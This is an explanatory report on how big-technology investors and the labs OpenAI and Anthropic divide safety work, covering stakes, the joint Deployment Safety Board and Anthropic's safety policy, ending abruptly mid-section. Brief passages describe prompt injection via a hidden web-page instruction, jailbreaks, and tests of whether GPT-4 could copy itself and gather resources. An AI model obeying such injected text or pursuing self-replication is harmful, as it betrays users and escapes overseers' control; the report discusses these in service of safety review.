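# How big-technology investors and their partner AI labs divide safety work

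## The investors, the labs and the safety work they divide

Microsoft, Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in partner labs that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Microsoft has long funded OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Amazon and Google fund Anthropic, which makes Claude. The investors also rent computing power to the labs and sell the labs' models to their own customers, usually alongside rival models they built themselves.

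When a customer of Microsoft, Amazon or Google uses a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, who has checked that it is safe? The ride-hailing company Lyft, for example, runs its customer-service assistant on Claude, which it gets through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Anthropic trained the model, Amazon runs it, and Lyft built the assistant. Any of the three could test the model, put a filter on it or watch for misuse, but a passenger using the assistant can't tell which of them did.

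Part of the answer lies in who owns what and who sells what.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must weigh a public purpose along with profit. Microsoft then held roughly 27 percent of the company, counting all claims that can convert into stock as if they had, and OpenAI valued that stake at about $135 billion. The share was still about 27 percent at the end of March 2026, according to a commentary on Microsoft's quarterly filing on Bubbles, a site that gathers blog posts. By then Microsoft had paid $11.8 billion of the $13 billion it had promised. New money from other investors would reduce Microsoft's percentage.

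Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their contract in April 2026. Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership* list the same new terms. Microsoft keeps a license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. New OpenAI products go on sale first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. OpenAI may now sell all its products through any cloud. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, but Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a revenue share.

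OpenAI is also a huge customer of Microsoft. It promised in October 2025 to buy $250 billion of Azure services, according to notes on the deal by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood. Bishop (2026), in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, cites a Microsoft filing showing that OpenAI brought the company $10 billion of revenue in the quarter that ended on September 30, 2026, about 11 percent of its total. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to June 2026, records a net gain of $6.5 billion on its investment in OpenAI, mostly an accounting effect of the reorganization, after a net loss of $4.8 billion the year before. Microsoft therefore has a direct interest in OpenAI's models reaching the market, and part of that interest remains even when another company sells them.

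### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after a sale at $83 each that valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports from the final prospectus, the legal document for the sale, that Amazon holds 14.6 percent and Google 13.4 percent. At the sale price, those stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion.

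Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and Google about $33 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) breaks down Amazon's investment using Amazon's quarterly filing: $8 billion in convertible notes (loans that can turn into stock) between 2023 and 2025, then $10 billion in preferred stock in the second quarter of 2026. Amazon has not converted all of the notes. Converting them all would raise its stake to 23.6 percent, but the contract allows conversion only while the stake is at or below 12 percent, and Amazon chose not to waive that limit for the listing.

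Both investors have promised Anthropic more money, much of which depends, or can depend, on its sales. In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion and agreed to add up to $20 billion if Anthropic meets what Amazon calls "certain commercial milestones". Amazon had $15 billion of that left to pay at the end of June. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, reports that Google also committed up to $40 billion in April, with $10 billion at once and the rest dependent on milestones. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, the contracts that Anthropic published with its filing allow Google to tie that $30 billion to revenue targets.

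The investors hold Class N stock, which has the same economic rights as ordinary shares but no voting rights except where the law requires them. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the holders of this stock are mainly "strategic business partners", and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the investors, has the power to elect a majority of the board.

Money also flows from the labs to their investors. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036. It owes these sums even if it does not use the computers. Amazon calls itself Anthropic's primary provider for training and cloud services, and is to supply computing capacity that draws up to 5 gigawatts of electricity. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts all of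 Anthropic's computing commitments, including these, at roughly $800 billion.

A business can buy Claude through its existing account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic, according to the filing described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). These sales made up 11 percent of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44 percent in the first nine months of 2026.

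### Ties that cross the original pairs

Big-technology investors and their partner labs no longer fall into two camps. Until recently, it was fair to put Microsoft and OpenAI in one and Amazon, Google and Anthropic in the other.

Microsoft committed up to $5 billion to Anthropic in November 2025, and Anthropic committed to spending $30 billion on Azure, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, which credits the figures to Anthropic. Microsoft made another investment a year later, as one of seven companies that together paid about $26 billion for non-voting stock at the time of Anthropic's listing (Anthropic, 2026). Google paid about $10 billion of that, but Anthropic's announcement does not give Microsoft's share.

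Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyzes Microsoft's business, reports that Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI as part of a wider cloud deal. That investment was only a plan, whereas Amazon's own accounts show that it has already put $18 billion into Anthropic. Quartz (2026) relays press reports that Microsoft considered suing Amazon and OpenAI over the plan. It did not sue, and the April contract cleared the way for Amazon and Google to host OpenAI's models on their clouds.

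Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and says it does not expect to be able to foresee or manage every conflict that results. Google sells Gemini to many of the businesses that Anthropic wants as customers, and Amazon has its own Nova models. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into these partnerships when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, told Axios in November that the investors' stakes create the deep conflicts that regulators had worried about.

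An agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI about checking a model does not automatically cover Claude on Azure or an OpenAI model that a customer buys from Amazon. Because the ties between investors and labs cross, an investor may need a different arrangement for each lab whose models it sells, and a lab may face different checks on each cloud.

### Five stages of safety work

"Checking that a model is safe" is several jobs, and they call for different kinds of access.

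After a model has learned from an enormous body of text, the lab trains it further on examples and graded answers so that it behaves safely, for instance by refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent. This training requires control of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. The lab always has that control, but an investor can do the training only if a license gives it the weights and lets it change them. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models makes this at least conceivable for Microsoft.

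Specialists test for dangerous capabilities to find out what a malicious user could do with the model, such as break into a company's network. They often learn most from a version that has not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests, because a refusal can hide an ability. The lab has such versions. An investor can test the finished model as any customer could, and can run deeper tests if the lab gives it more access.

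Approving a model for release involves two decisions. The lab decides whether to release the model outside the company, and the investor decides whether to offer it on its own cloud or build it into its products. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a safety framework, a set of rules for testing models for severe risks and deciding whether to release them. Microsoft and OpenAI also have a joint Deployment Safety Board that reviews certain models before release. Testing and approval together make up the pre-release review.

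Safeguards added to the product can be filters that screen questions and answers, standing instructions to the model, or limits on what an AI agent may do with a customer's files and money. Much of this work falls to the deployer, the company that puts the model into a product or service, whether or not it trained the model. Lyft deploys Claude, as does Amazon in its customer-service software, Amazon Connect.

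Monitoring use, or abuse monitoring, begins once the model is released. Someone has to review records of what people ask for and close the accounts of those doing harm. The company that runs the service holds those records first, and that company can vary even within one cloud. Amazon's customers can reach Claude through Bedrock, or they can use their Amazon accounts to open the Claude Platform, Anthropic's own service for developers. Different companies may therefore hold the records of two businesses that both pay Amazon for Claude.

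| Stage | Can the partner lab do it? | Can the investor do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to behave safely | Yes | Only with the weights and permission to change them |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Yes, on every version | Yes, on the versions it can reach |
| Approving release | Yes, for release anywhere | Yes, for its own cloud and products |
| Adding safeguards to the product | Yes, in its own products and in the service it supplies | Yes, in its own products and cloud |
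| Monitoring use | Yes, where it runs the service or receives the records | Yes, where it runs the service or receives the records |

Both companies can do at least some of the work at every stage except training. But this doesn't oblige either of them to do it, and two things can go wrong when nobody has settled which company is responsible.

### Responsibility gaps and double counting

A responsibility gap is a safety task that no company clearly has both the duty and the means to do. For example, a criminal might split the preparation of a cyberattack between an account with the lab and an account on an investor's cloud. Each half would look like ordinary programming. The lab's investigators would recognize the attack if they saw both halves, but they don't have the investor's records. The investor doesn't have the lab's records, and perhaps no contract obliges it to look for this kind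 of pattern. Both companies could monitor conscientiously and still miss the attack.

Double counting means presenting one piece of safety work as two companies' separate efforts. Suppose a lab tests whether its new model can help someone make a biological weapon, and publishes a reassuring result. The investor then writes in its own safety report that models on its cloud are tested for biological risks, meaning the lab's test. A customer who reads both documents will think that each company ran its own test.

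The difference matters because a second check gets its value from being independent of the first. Suppose a test misses a particular danger one time in ten. If two companies test separately and their errors are unrelated, both will miss it one time in a hundred (1/10 × 1/10). If they share a single test, the figure is still one in ten, no matter how many reports repeat the result. Real second checks usually fall somewhere in between, because teams that use similar methods tend to miss similar things.

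When an investor and its partner lab are vague about who does what, they can end up doing too little safety work and also counting some of it twice. These two problems tend to affect different tasks. A pre-release test yields a result that a company can publish, so both partners have a reason to take credit for it. Abuse monitoring costs money every day and often leaves nothing to show when it succeeds, so each partner has some reason to hope the other is handling it. Double counting can also hide a gap. If the investor treats the lab's test as its own second check, the paperwork will appear to show two checks when only one was done.

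### Three views of the division

People disagree about what role investors should play in safety work. Some favor joint review because a second company with its own reputation at stake can catch what the lab missed or delay a launch that the lab is rushing. Others would leave safety to the lab, which knows the model best, and would rather hold one company clearly accountable than have two that can blame each other. Still others complain that investors now influence the labs through money, computing power and access to customers without taking on comparable responsibility.

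## The case for joint review: the Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI put joint review into practice with the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), whose procedures they set up in 2021. Much of their public information about it dates from October 2023, just before the UK hosted an international summit on AI safety. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) says the government had asked several leading AI companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas. Microsoft and OpenAI each sent a submission. Microsoft (2023) advised reading the two submissions together for a full account of how the companies handle OpenAI's models in Microsoft's products.

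### Microsoft's argument for a second check

Microsoft wrote that its efforts "build upon and complement" what OpenAI does while developing a model. OpenAI trains and tests the model, the two companies review it together, and Microsoft then tests the product it builds on the model.

The argument relies on the difference between a model and a product. A model that behaves well in a plain chat window may behave differently once it can search the web or read someone's email. Microsoft lists prompt injection as one danger, where text from a user or an outsider makes the system do something unintended. For example, a web page could contain a hidden instruction to ask the reader for a password. OpenAI could test the bare model for months without finding this problem, because the bare model never opens web pages. Microsoft knows it is about to connect the model to a search engine, so it has good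 reason to look for the problem.

Testing the product also shows whether the safeguards around the model work. Some failures get past both the model's training and the filters that Microsoft adds. Microsoft looks for these through red teaming, deliberately trying to make a system fail. Its testers repeat each attack over several rounds because a model's answers vary, so an attack that fails once may succeed the next time.

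These arguments are reasonable even if OpenAI was not careless, but they mostly support Microsoft testing its own products, which any deployer should do anyway. A joint board also needs a reason for the two companies to decide together whether the underlying model is ready. Microsoft's reason was that frontier models would need a comprehensive review of their safety and alignment (roughly, whether a model does what people intend) before release, and that the companies should not wait for a law to require one.

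### From a threshold to a launch

The procedure starts with capability thresholds that Microsoft and OpenAI defined together. A model that reaches one needs a review before its first release or before a later deployment in a product. Neither company specified the thresholds in its submission. It makes sense to base them on capability rather than size because better algorithms can make a model much more capable without making it much bigger, as OpenAI (2023) noted about the separate safety framework it was then writing.

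Staff from the two companies then prepare what Microsoft calls artefacts, detailed files on the model's risks. They draw on Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, its internal rulebook, and on OpenAI's experience of building and releasing models. The files record how the companies identified, measured and managed those risks. They cover adversarial tests and evaluations by outsiders "as appropriate", so outside evaluation is apparently not always required.

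OpenAI's submission gives some idea of what this evidence might look like for GPT-4, its most capable model at the time, although neither company says which results reached the board. Outside testers examined whether GPT-4 could help someone obtain chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They concluded that access to the model was not enough by itself but sometimes cut several hours from the research. Security experts found that GPT-4 could explain some software weaknesses but was poor at writing attacks that exploit them. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether early versions could copy themselves and gather resources on their own, and found them ineffective at it. After the security tests, OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse malicious hacking requests.

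The board's review includes what Microsoft calls capability discovery, or finding out what the model can do. According to OpenAI, the board also strongly emphasized adversarial testing and explicitly considered alignment. It dealt only with deployment, not with whether to train a model of a certain size or ability, so a dangerous model could already exist by the time the board reviewed it.

Microsoft alone then reviews the product before release, checking that the safeguards suit the model and work as intended. Microsoft (2023) had voluntarily committed that July to red teaming high-risk applications. By October it was setting up procedures for its AI Red Team to test every generative AI product it rated high-risk. The team is separate from the groups that build models and products. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, chaired the Responsible AI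 Council, which brought senior leaders together to settle hard cases.

Microsoft also said it was preparing to have independent experts test highly capable new models before release, but only models that Microsoft itself might train. OpenAI arranged the outside tests of GPT-4.

### How the companies divided the work on Bing Chat

Microsoft's worked example is Bing Chat, the assistant it added to its search engine in February 2023. Bing Chat ran on a model that OpenAI did not release as GPT-4 until March.

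Microsoft's work on the model "began with extensive red teaming in collaboration with OpenAI". Its account of the launch describes no other model-level work, and the rest is about the product. Before a limited preview, experts from several fields attacked the application over many rounds. Other testers used it as ordinary people would, looking for unintended harm. Microsoft developed new metrics for harmful content, claims unsupported by the sources, and jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's rules. It partly automated the measurements so that it could repeat them whenever the product changed.

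Microsoft's safeguards were also specific to the product. The company released Bing Chat in stages, linked answers to their sources, and ran classifiers and filters that could block a harmful reply. It gave the model standing instructions and capped the number of exchanges in a session, because long conversations tended to drift.

This supports Microsoft's claim that it adds something. OpenAI could not have trained a cap on the length of Bing conversations into GPT-4, or decided how a search page should show its sources. The account is much weaker evidence of how well the division worked, because it lists activities and hardly any results. It omits how many serious problems the testers found, how often the filters failed, and whether any of the testers' findings delayed the launch.

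Microsoft also doesn't mention the Deployment Safety Board in its account of Bing Chat. This is surprising, since OpenAI calls GPT-4 the first deployment eligible for the board's review, and Bing Chat brought GPT-4 to the public before OpenAI did. The omission may only reflect how Microsoft organized its submission, which describes Bing Chat in a part about testing and the board in another part about increasingly capable models. Still, Microsoft's best example of shared safety work describes no action by the joint board.

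### Whose board it was, and what it could decide

The DSB belonged to both Microsoft and OpenAI, though some reports call it OpenAI's own board. Microsoft called it "our joint Microsoft-OpenAI Deployment Safety Board", and OpenAI described it to the UK government as a joint board with Microsoft. It also covered launches by both companies, which would be unusual for an internal OpenAI committee.

The two submissions differ on how much power the board had. OpenAI wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". Microsoft wrote only that reaching a threshold triggers a review. If only a review is required, a company can launch regardless of the findings, so OpenAI's wording is the better evidence that the board had real authority, particularly because it covers both companies' launches.

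Neither company told the UK government who sat on the board, how many members each side appointed, or how they voted. Suppose Microsoft wanted to launch a product and OpenAI's members thought the model wasn't ready. If approval had to be unanimous, OpenAI's members could block the launch. If each side had equal numbers and the majority ruled, the board would be deadlocked and somebody else would have to decide. If senior Microsoft executives could overrule the board, its decision would only be advisory. All of these arrangements fit what the companies wrote, but they would give OpenAI very different amounts of control over a Microsoft product.

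The record of past reviews is almost as thin. Microsoft said that the board's process had covered "several frontier models, including GPT-4", and named no others. If GPT-4 was the first eligible deployment, as OpenAI said, the original ChatGPT of November 2022 must have fallen below the threshold. The submissions contain no minutes, decision dates or examples of models that the board delayed or sent back. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4, which describes the model's risks and testing, but it is not a record of the board's decision. *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, a post on the forum LessWrong, links to both companies' statements about the board and concludes that the details "are opaque".

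### OpenAI's own release bodies after 2023

OpenAI warned in its submission that the board's role might change. At the time, OpenAI was writing its Preparedness Framework, which covers the safety of its most capable models, and planned to use lessons from the board's review of GPT-4.

OpenAI presented the framework in December 2023 as part of a larger approach to safety. It gave the company a way to make release decisions without involving Microsoft. An advisory group would review safety reports and send them to OpenAI's executives and board. The executives would decide, and the board could reverse the decision, according to The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023). In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) says this Safety Advisory Group draws on different parts of the company to assess risks and safeguards and make recommendations.

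OpenAI's directors added a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. That September it became an independent oversight committee, chaired by the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) sets out its powers more clearly than either company ever did for the joint board. Company leaders brief the committee on safety tests for major releases. The committee oversees launches together with the full board of directors, and it can delay one until the company has dealt with its concerns. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

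The committee's independence is disputed. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's business, and each has its own board of directors. *OpenAI Report Card*, a site run by critics of the company, points out that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the board of the business. The critics argue that these nine have to serve both a charitable mission and the company's investors. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined in September 2026. Bret Taylor, the Foundation's chair, said in its announcement that Christiano would strengthen the committee's work.

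These bodies may well be a better check on OpenAI than the joint board was. But they don't replace it, because they govern only OpenAI's releases, and the joint board was supposed to approve Microsoft's launches too. If the joint board stopped meeting, OpenAI's committee could still hold back ChatGPT, but OpenAI's description of the committee includes no power to hold back a Microsoft product that runs on a model Microsoft already has.

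OpenAI's more recent rules also leave Microsoft out. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (Microsoft has a separate document with the same name) explains how it complies with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI assigns legal responsibility to its American and Irish companies, and gives roles to the Safety Advisory Group, the Safety and Security Committee and outside experts. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. The framework does not mention Microsoft or a joint board.

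OpenAI now brings in outside reviewers other than its investor, Microsoft. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four organizations that will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI has also turned to stages that the joint board never covered. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers research and internal use as well as public release.

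### Safety in the revised partnership terms

Microsoft and OpenAI have also renegotiated their partnership, and the new terms could have included joint review. In a joint statement in September 2025, the companies announced a non-binding memorandum and cited their "shared commitment to safety", but they named no procedure for acting on that commitment (Microsoft, 2025).

The agreement OpenAI (2025) announced that October is more specific. A panel of independent experts must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it has defined as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models include those built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". If Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI before any declaration, the resulting models are subject to limits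 tied to computing power, which OpenAI said were far above the size of the systems used to train the leading models at the time.

None of this is a pre-release review. The expert panel decides whether a system counts as AGI. Under the October terms, that decision affected how long OpenAI shared its revenue and how long Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. It does not determine whether a system is safe to release, since a system well short of AGI could still be dangerous. The guardrails come closer to what a joint board would do, but OpenAI did not define them or name anyone to judge whether they were good enough.

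In February, OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed that these terms still held, including the process for AGI (OpenAI, 2026). Under the April agreement, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on OpenAI's technological progress. Microsoft's summary of that agreement includes no safety term, but it is only a few paragraphs long, so the contract may still have one.

None of these four announcements mentions the board, and neither does OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, so they don't show whether it still operates. The omissions are only weak evidence that it closed. Companies announcing a deal about money and licenses might easily leave out a review committee, and OpenAI refers readers of its framework to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for more on how it governs deployment. Microsoft promised in 2023 to publish a yearly transparency report on its AI governance, where the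 board's later work would belong, but that promise doesn't show that the work continued. The 2023 submissions establish that the board existed and had reviewed several models by then. Anyone who wants to count it as a safeguard for the models of late 2026 needs newer evidence, such as the date and outcome of a recent review.

### Could either company release without it?

A joint review protects the public only if neither company can release a model without it. If the review is optional, a company will be most tempted to skip it when it is in a hurry, which is also when a second opinion is most useful. The requirement has to bind Microsoft as well as OpenAI, because a model that OpenAI has held back for more safety training could still reach the public through a Microsoft product.

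Microsoft has the technical means to do this. OpenAI said in 2023 that it shared the weights of its most powerful models only with Microsoft. Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft kept its rights to the weights and to the code for fine-tuning, the further training that changes how a finished model behaves. The LessWrong post concludes that OpenAI's caution might not matter much if Microsoft can make its own decision. One commenter adds that Microsoft could take an OpenAI model, train it less carefully and release it. OpenAI no longer needs Microsoft's cloud to reach customers. Each company can now release a frontier model without the other's help, so joint review depends on a rule that both follow.

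Microsoft would probably reply that there was such a rule. OpenAI said that the board approved deployments by either company, and a company that needs approval can't go ahead without it. Microsoft could add that its product review still takes place if the joint review misses something. It could also cite its statement to the UK government supporting licensing for highly capable models, which would give the final say to a regulator that neither company could ignore.

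The product review is a poor substitute in the case that matters most, when Microsoft is the company in a hurry, because Microsoft is then also the reviewer and OpenAI has no say. Licensing would solve the problem, but it was a proposal for governments, so the board could not rely on it. That leaves the approval rule, and whether it bound the two companies depends on what they did when a launch was urgent. Reports that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the board's approval suggest that the rule did not always bind them.

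## The case for leaving safety to the lab: Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Amazon and Anthropic chose a simpler arrangement than Microsoft and OpenAI did. When they became partners in 2023, they left Anthropic to decide whether its models were safe to release, so there was no joint approval for either company to skip.

Anthropic announced in *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* that Amazon would invest up to $4 billion for a minority stake. Anthropic's governance would not change, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would continue to guide the company under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. Anthropic would test new models before deployment, as the policy required. Amazon promised to promote and follow good safety practices on Bedrock.

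The announcement does not set up a joint review body. The joint technical work it describes is on Trainium and Inferentia, Amazon's chips for training and running AI models.

The announcement also doesn't make either company responsible for testing customized versions of Claude, though it promises customization "while limiting the potential for harmful outcomes". Amazon's customers would be able to fine-tune Claude on Bedrock with their own material. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the customer means no harm, so a customized Claude may be less safe than the one Anthropic tested.

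### Why one decision-maker might be safer

The best argument for this arrangement is that it makes clear who is responsible. If Claude helped someone carry out a cyberattack, customers and regulators would know which company had tested the model and approved its release. If a joint board had approved the release, each company could blame the other's vote.

Leaving the investor out also removes a conflict of interest. If Amazon had a vote on Claude releases, it would usually gain by voting yes because it profits from Claude's sales, though it might sometimes gain by voting no because it sells its own models. Either way, its vote would be hard to trust as a judgment about safety.

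The lab can still get a second opinion from someone other than its investor. Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub, a website about its safety practices, that two government bodies (the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation) and the nonprofit METR have tested its models. None of them sells Claude, so they can provide some of the independence of a joint board without an investor's conflict of interest.

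Outside testers don't have a joint board's authority, though. They tell Anthropic what they found, and Anthropic decides what to do about it. OpenAI described the Deployment Safety Board as a body that approved launches, which is a much stronger check if the companies respect it. Anthropic's arrangement includes no such body outside the company, so it depends on how well Anthropic's own people decide and on what might push them toward a release.

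### Shares without votes

Amazon and Google can't use their non-voting Class N shares to overrule Anthropic's management or elect directors. The Trust chooses most of the board. According to Anthropic's October 2026 registration statement, a company the seven co-founders set up holds a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Even an investor with ordinary voting shares couldn't outvote the founders on those matters.

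Class N shares generally turn into voting shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, so a buyer of Amazon's shares could gain voting rights that Amazon cannot use itself.

Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company and to have expertise in areas such as AI safety and national security. But the Trust may be less powerful than its right to elect a majority of the board suggests. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who read the filing closely, concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and can overrule the Trust with the employees' support. He considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, leaving safety to the lab mostly means leaving it to the founders. Responsibility is still clear in that case, but Anthropic is less protected from business pressure than the 2023 announcement implied.

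The investors learn things about Anthropic that an ordinary shareholder wouldn't. Lichtenberg quotes the final prospectus's warning that the cloud companies have "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms across the platforms they operate". They may also learn enough about Anthropic's operations to help their own competing products. This commercial information does not include test results for an unreleased model or give an investor any power to delay its release.

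The contracts could give investors a say over releases that the share structure doesn't reveal. Anthropic published an investors' rights agreement with the filing, along with five financing agreements with Amazon's cloud business, Broadcom and Google. Investors' rights agreements usually deal with financial information and the sale of shares. Rijo reports that Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements under a rule that covers only information both confidential and not material. A veto over new models would surely matter to anyone buying the stock, so Anthropic would have struggled to justify blacking it out. This is an inference from the rule, and it doesn't cover contracts that Anthropic did not have to publish.

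The blacked-out passages include the revenue targets behind Google's funding. Google can make $30 billion depend on such targets, so a safety delay that reduced Anthropic's sales could also hold up money from Google. The pressure this creates depends on how demanding the targets are. Google has no vote on whether Anthropic releases a model, but its funding may still give Anthropic a reason not to delay a release.

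### Tests by the lab and by its investors

Anthropic, or outsiders it invites, do most of the known testing of Claude before release. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets thresholds for what a model can do and requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. The thresholds cover help with chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research in areas such as AI itself. Anthropic has staff and outsiders look for ways around a model's safeguards, and has outside experts test how well the model follows the rules on acceptable use.

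Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, explaining whether it has decided to continue developing and deploying its models given the risks. The reports go to its board and the Trust, and independent outside parties can review them. Amazon and Google can read them too, but Anthropic describes no role for investors in the decision.

Amazon's early account of its safety work was mostly about its own models. Amazon submitted *AI Safety Summit* (2023) to the UK government before the same summit for which Microsoft and OpenAI described their joint board. The submission lists Claude among the models on Bedrock, but the risk testing it describes concerns Titan, a family of models that Amazon built. Amazon asked whether Titan made serious harm more likely than internet access alone would, and concluded that it did not. It used specialists and outside testers when its developers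 lacked the knowledge to judge a risk.

One would expect this if Amazon was leaving the testing of Claude to Anthropic, though Amazon may have run tests that it didn't describe. Amazon did take on some enforcement. It said it could suspend Bedrock customers who broke its own rules or the model maker's. Anthropic could therefore write the rules for using Claude and leave Amazon to apply them to Bedrock customers.

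Companies outside Anthropic can also get a model early for defensive security work. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave launch partners access to Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding software flaws, so that they could fix these flaws before attackers found them. It later added more than 40 organizations that build or maintain critical software. An investor with this kind of access would learn a lot about what the model could do. But the project's purpose is to protect software, and a company can use the model to repair its own code without judging whether the public should have it.

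### Google as reviewer and rival

The argument for keeping investors out is strongest for Google, because its Gemini models are among Claude's main rivals at the frontier.

Suppose Google and Anthropic had a joint board that approved new models, and it was reviewing a version of Claude that was much better at programming than the current Gemini. Google's members would find out weeks before the public. They could ask for another round of tests, and Google could use the time to improve Gemini or cut its price. Even if they had good safety reasons for the delay, nobody outside the board could tell. If they approved the model quickly, critics could say that Google was protecting its stake in Anthropic.

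Google would also be an unusually capable reviewer. Its researchers build frontier models and have to look for many of the same dangers in Gemini, so they might notice something that Anthropic missed. As a compromise, a separate Google team could test Claude and send its findings to Anthropic, with no vote on the release and no contact with Gemini's developers. This would give Anthropic the benefit of Google's expertise while leaving Google much less chance to use the review against a competitor. The arrangement would still depend on Google keeping the two teams apart.

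Google can affect Anthropic's plans without a seat on a safety board because it supplies much of Anthropic's computing power. According to the prospectus that Lichtenberg describes, the cloud companies may put their own computing needs first, or those of other customers, including competitors of Anthropic that they have invested in. A shortage of computing power could delay a new model as effectively as a vote against it, without anyone having to give a safety reason.

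### A policy Anthropic can rewrite

An investor that leaves safety to Anthropic is relying on a policy that Anthropic can change. Anthropic did so in February 2026, when it dropped its commitment to pause, whatever its competitors did, if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle.

The change shows the weakness of citing a policy whose terms can later be revised. In 2023 Anthropic told Amazon's customers that it would test new models under its Responsible Scaling Policy. That statement was still true in March 2026, but the policy no longer included the promise to stop. The 2023 announcement does not mention any right for Amazon to approve policy changes or be told of them in advance.

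Anthropic says on its Transparency Hub that it updated the policy to reflect its current understanding of AI and of how to reduce catastrophic risk. Its later position on slowing AI development suggests a more specific reason. Mowshowitz takes the October filing to mean that Anthropic won't slow down on its own because it thinks this would do no good unless the whole industry did the same. He also says its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic made the filing eight months after it changed the policy, so the filing is only indirect evidence of its reasons.

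If the most careful lab stops while the others continue, the public still gets the others' models, and the careful lab has less money for safety research and less influence over what happens next. A company should also be able to revise a rule when it learns more about the danger the rule addresses.

But this reasoning makes competition part of the safety decision. Leaving safety to the lab was meant partly to keep an investor's commercial interest out, but Anthropic has a commercial interest of its own. It has to sell Claude, raise money and keep up with OpenAI and Google, and these would be reasons to release a model early even if Amazon owned no shares in it.

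Some of Anthropic's commitments are harder to drop. In December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53, California's frontier AI law, and with other regulations. The framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and the risk that an AI system sabotages people's work or escapes their control. The Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic calls voluntary, can go further than the law requires. Anthropic can rewrite that policy as it sees fit, but the compliance framework still has to satisfy regulators.

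Anthropic can also still decide to pause. It has to address in its risk reports whether development and deployment should continue, so the question comes up at least twice a year. But Anthropic now judges each case as it arises, when it knows how much money a delay would cost and how close its competitors are. An advance commitment is useful because the company makes it before it has those reasons to go ahead.

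Amazon and Google could protect themselves against further changes to Anthropic's policy without taking part in Anthropic's decisions. Each could state what testing it expects before it will offer a Claude model on its own cloud, and stop offering new ones if Anthropic's policy no longer met that standard. Anthropic would still decide whether to release a model, and each investor would be responsible only for whether to offer it on its cloud, which it already decides.

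### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

Four months after the policy change, Amazon challenged Anthropic's release decision on Fable 5, a general-use version of Mythos 5. But it did so through the US government, after the model came out on June 9, 2026.

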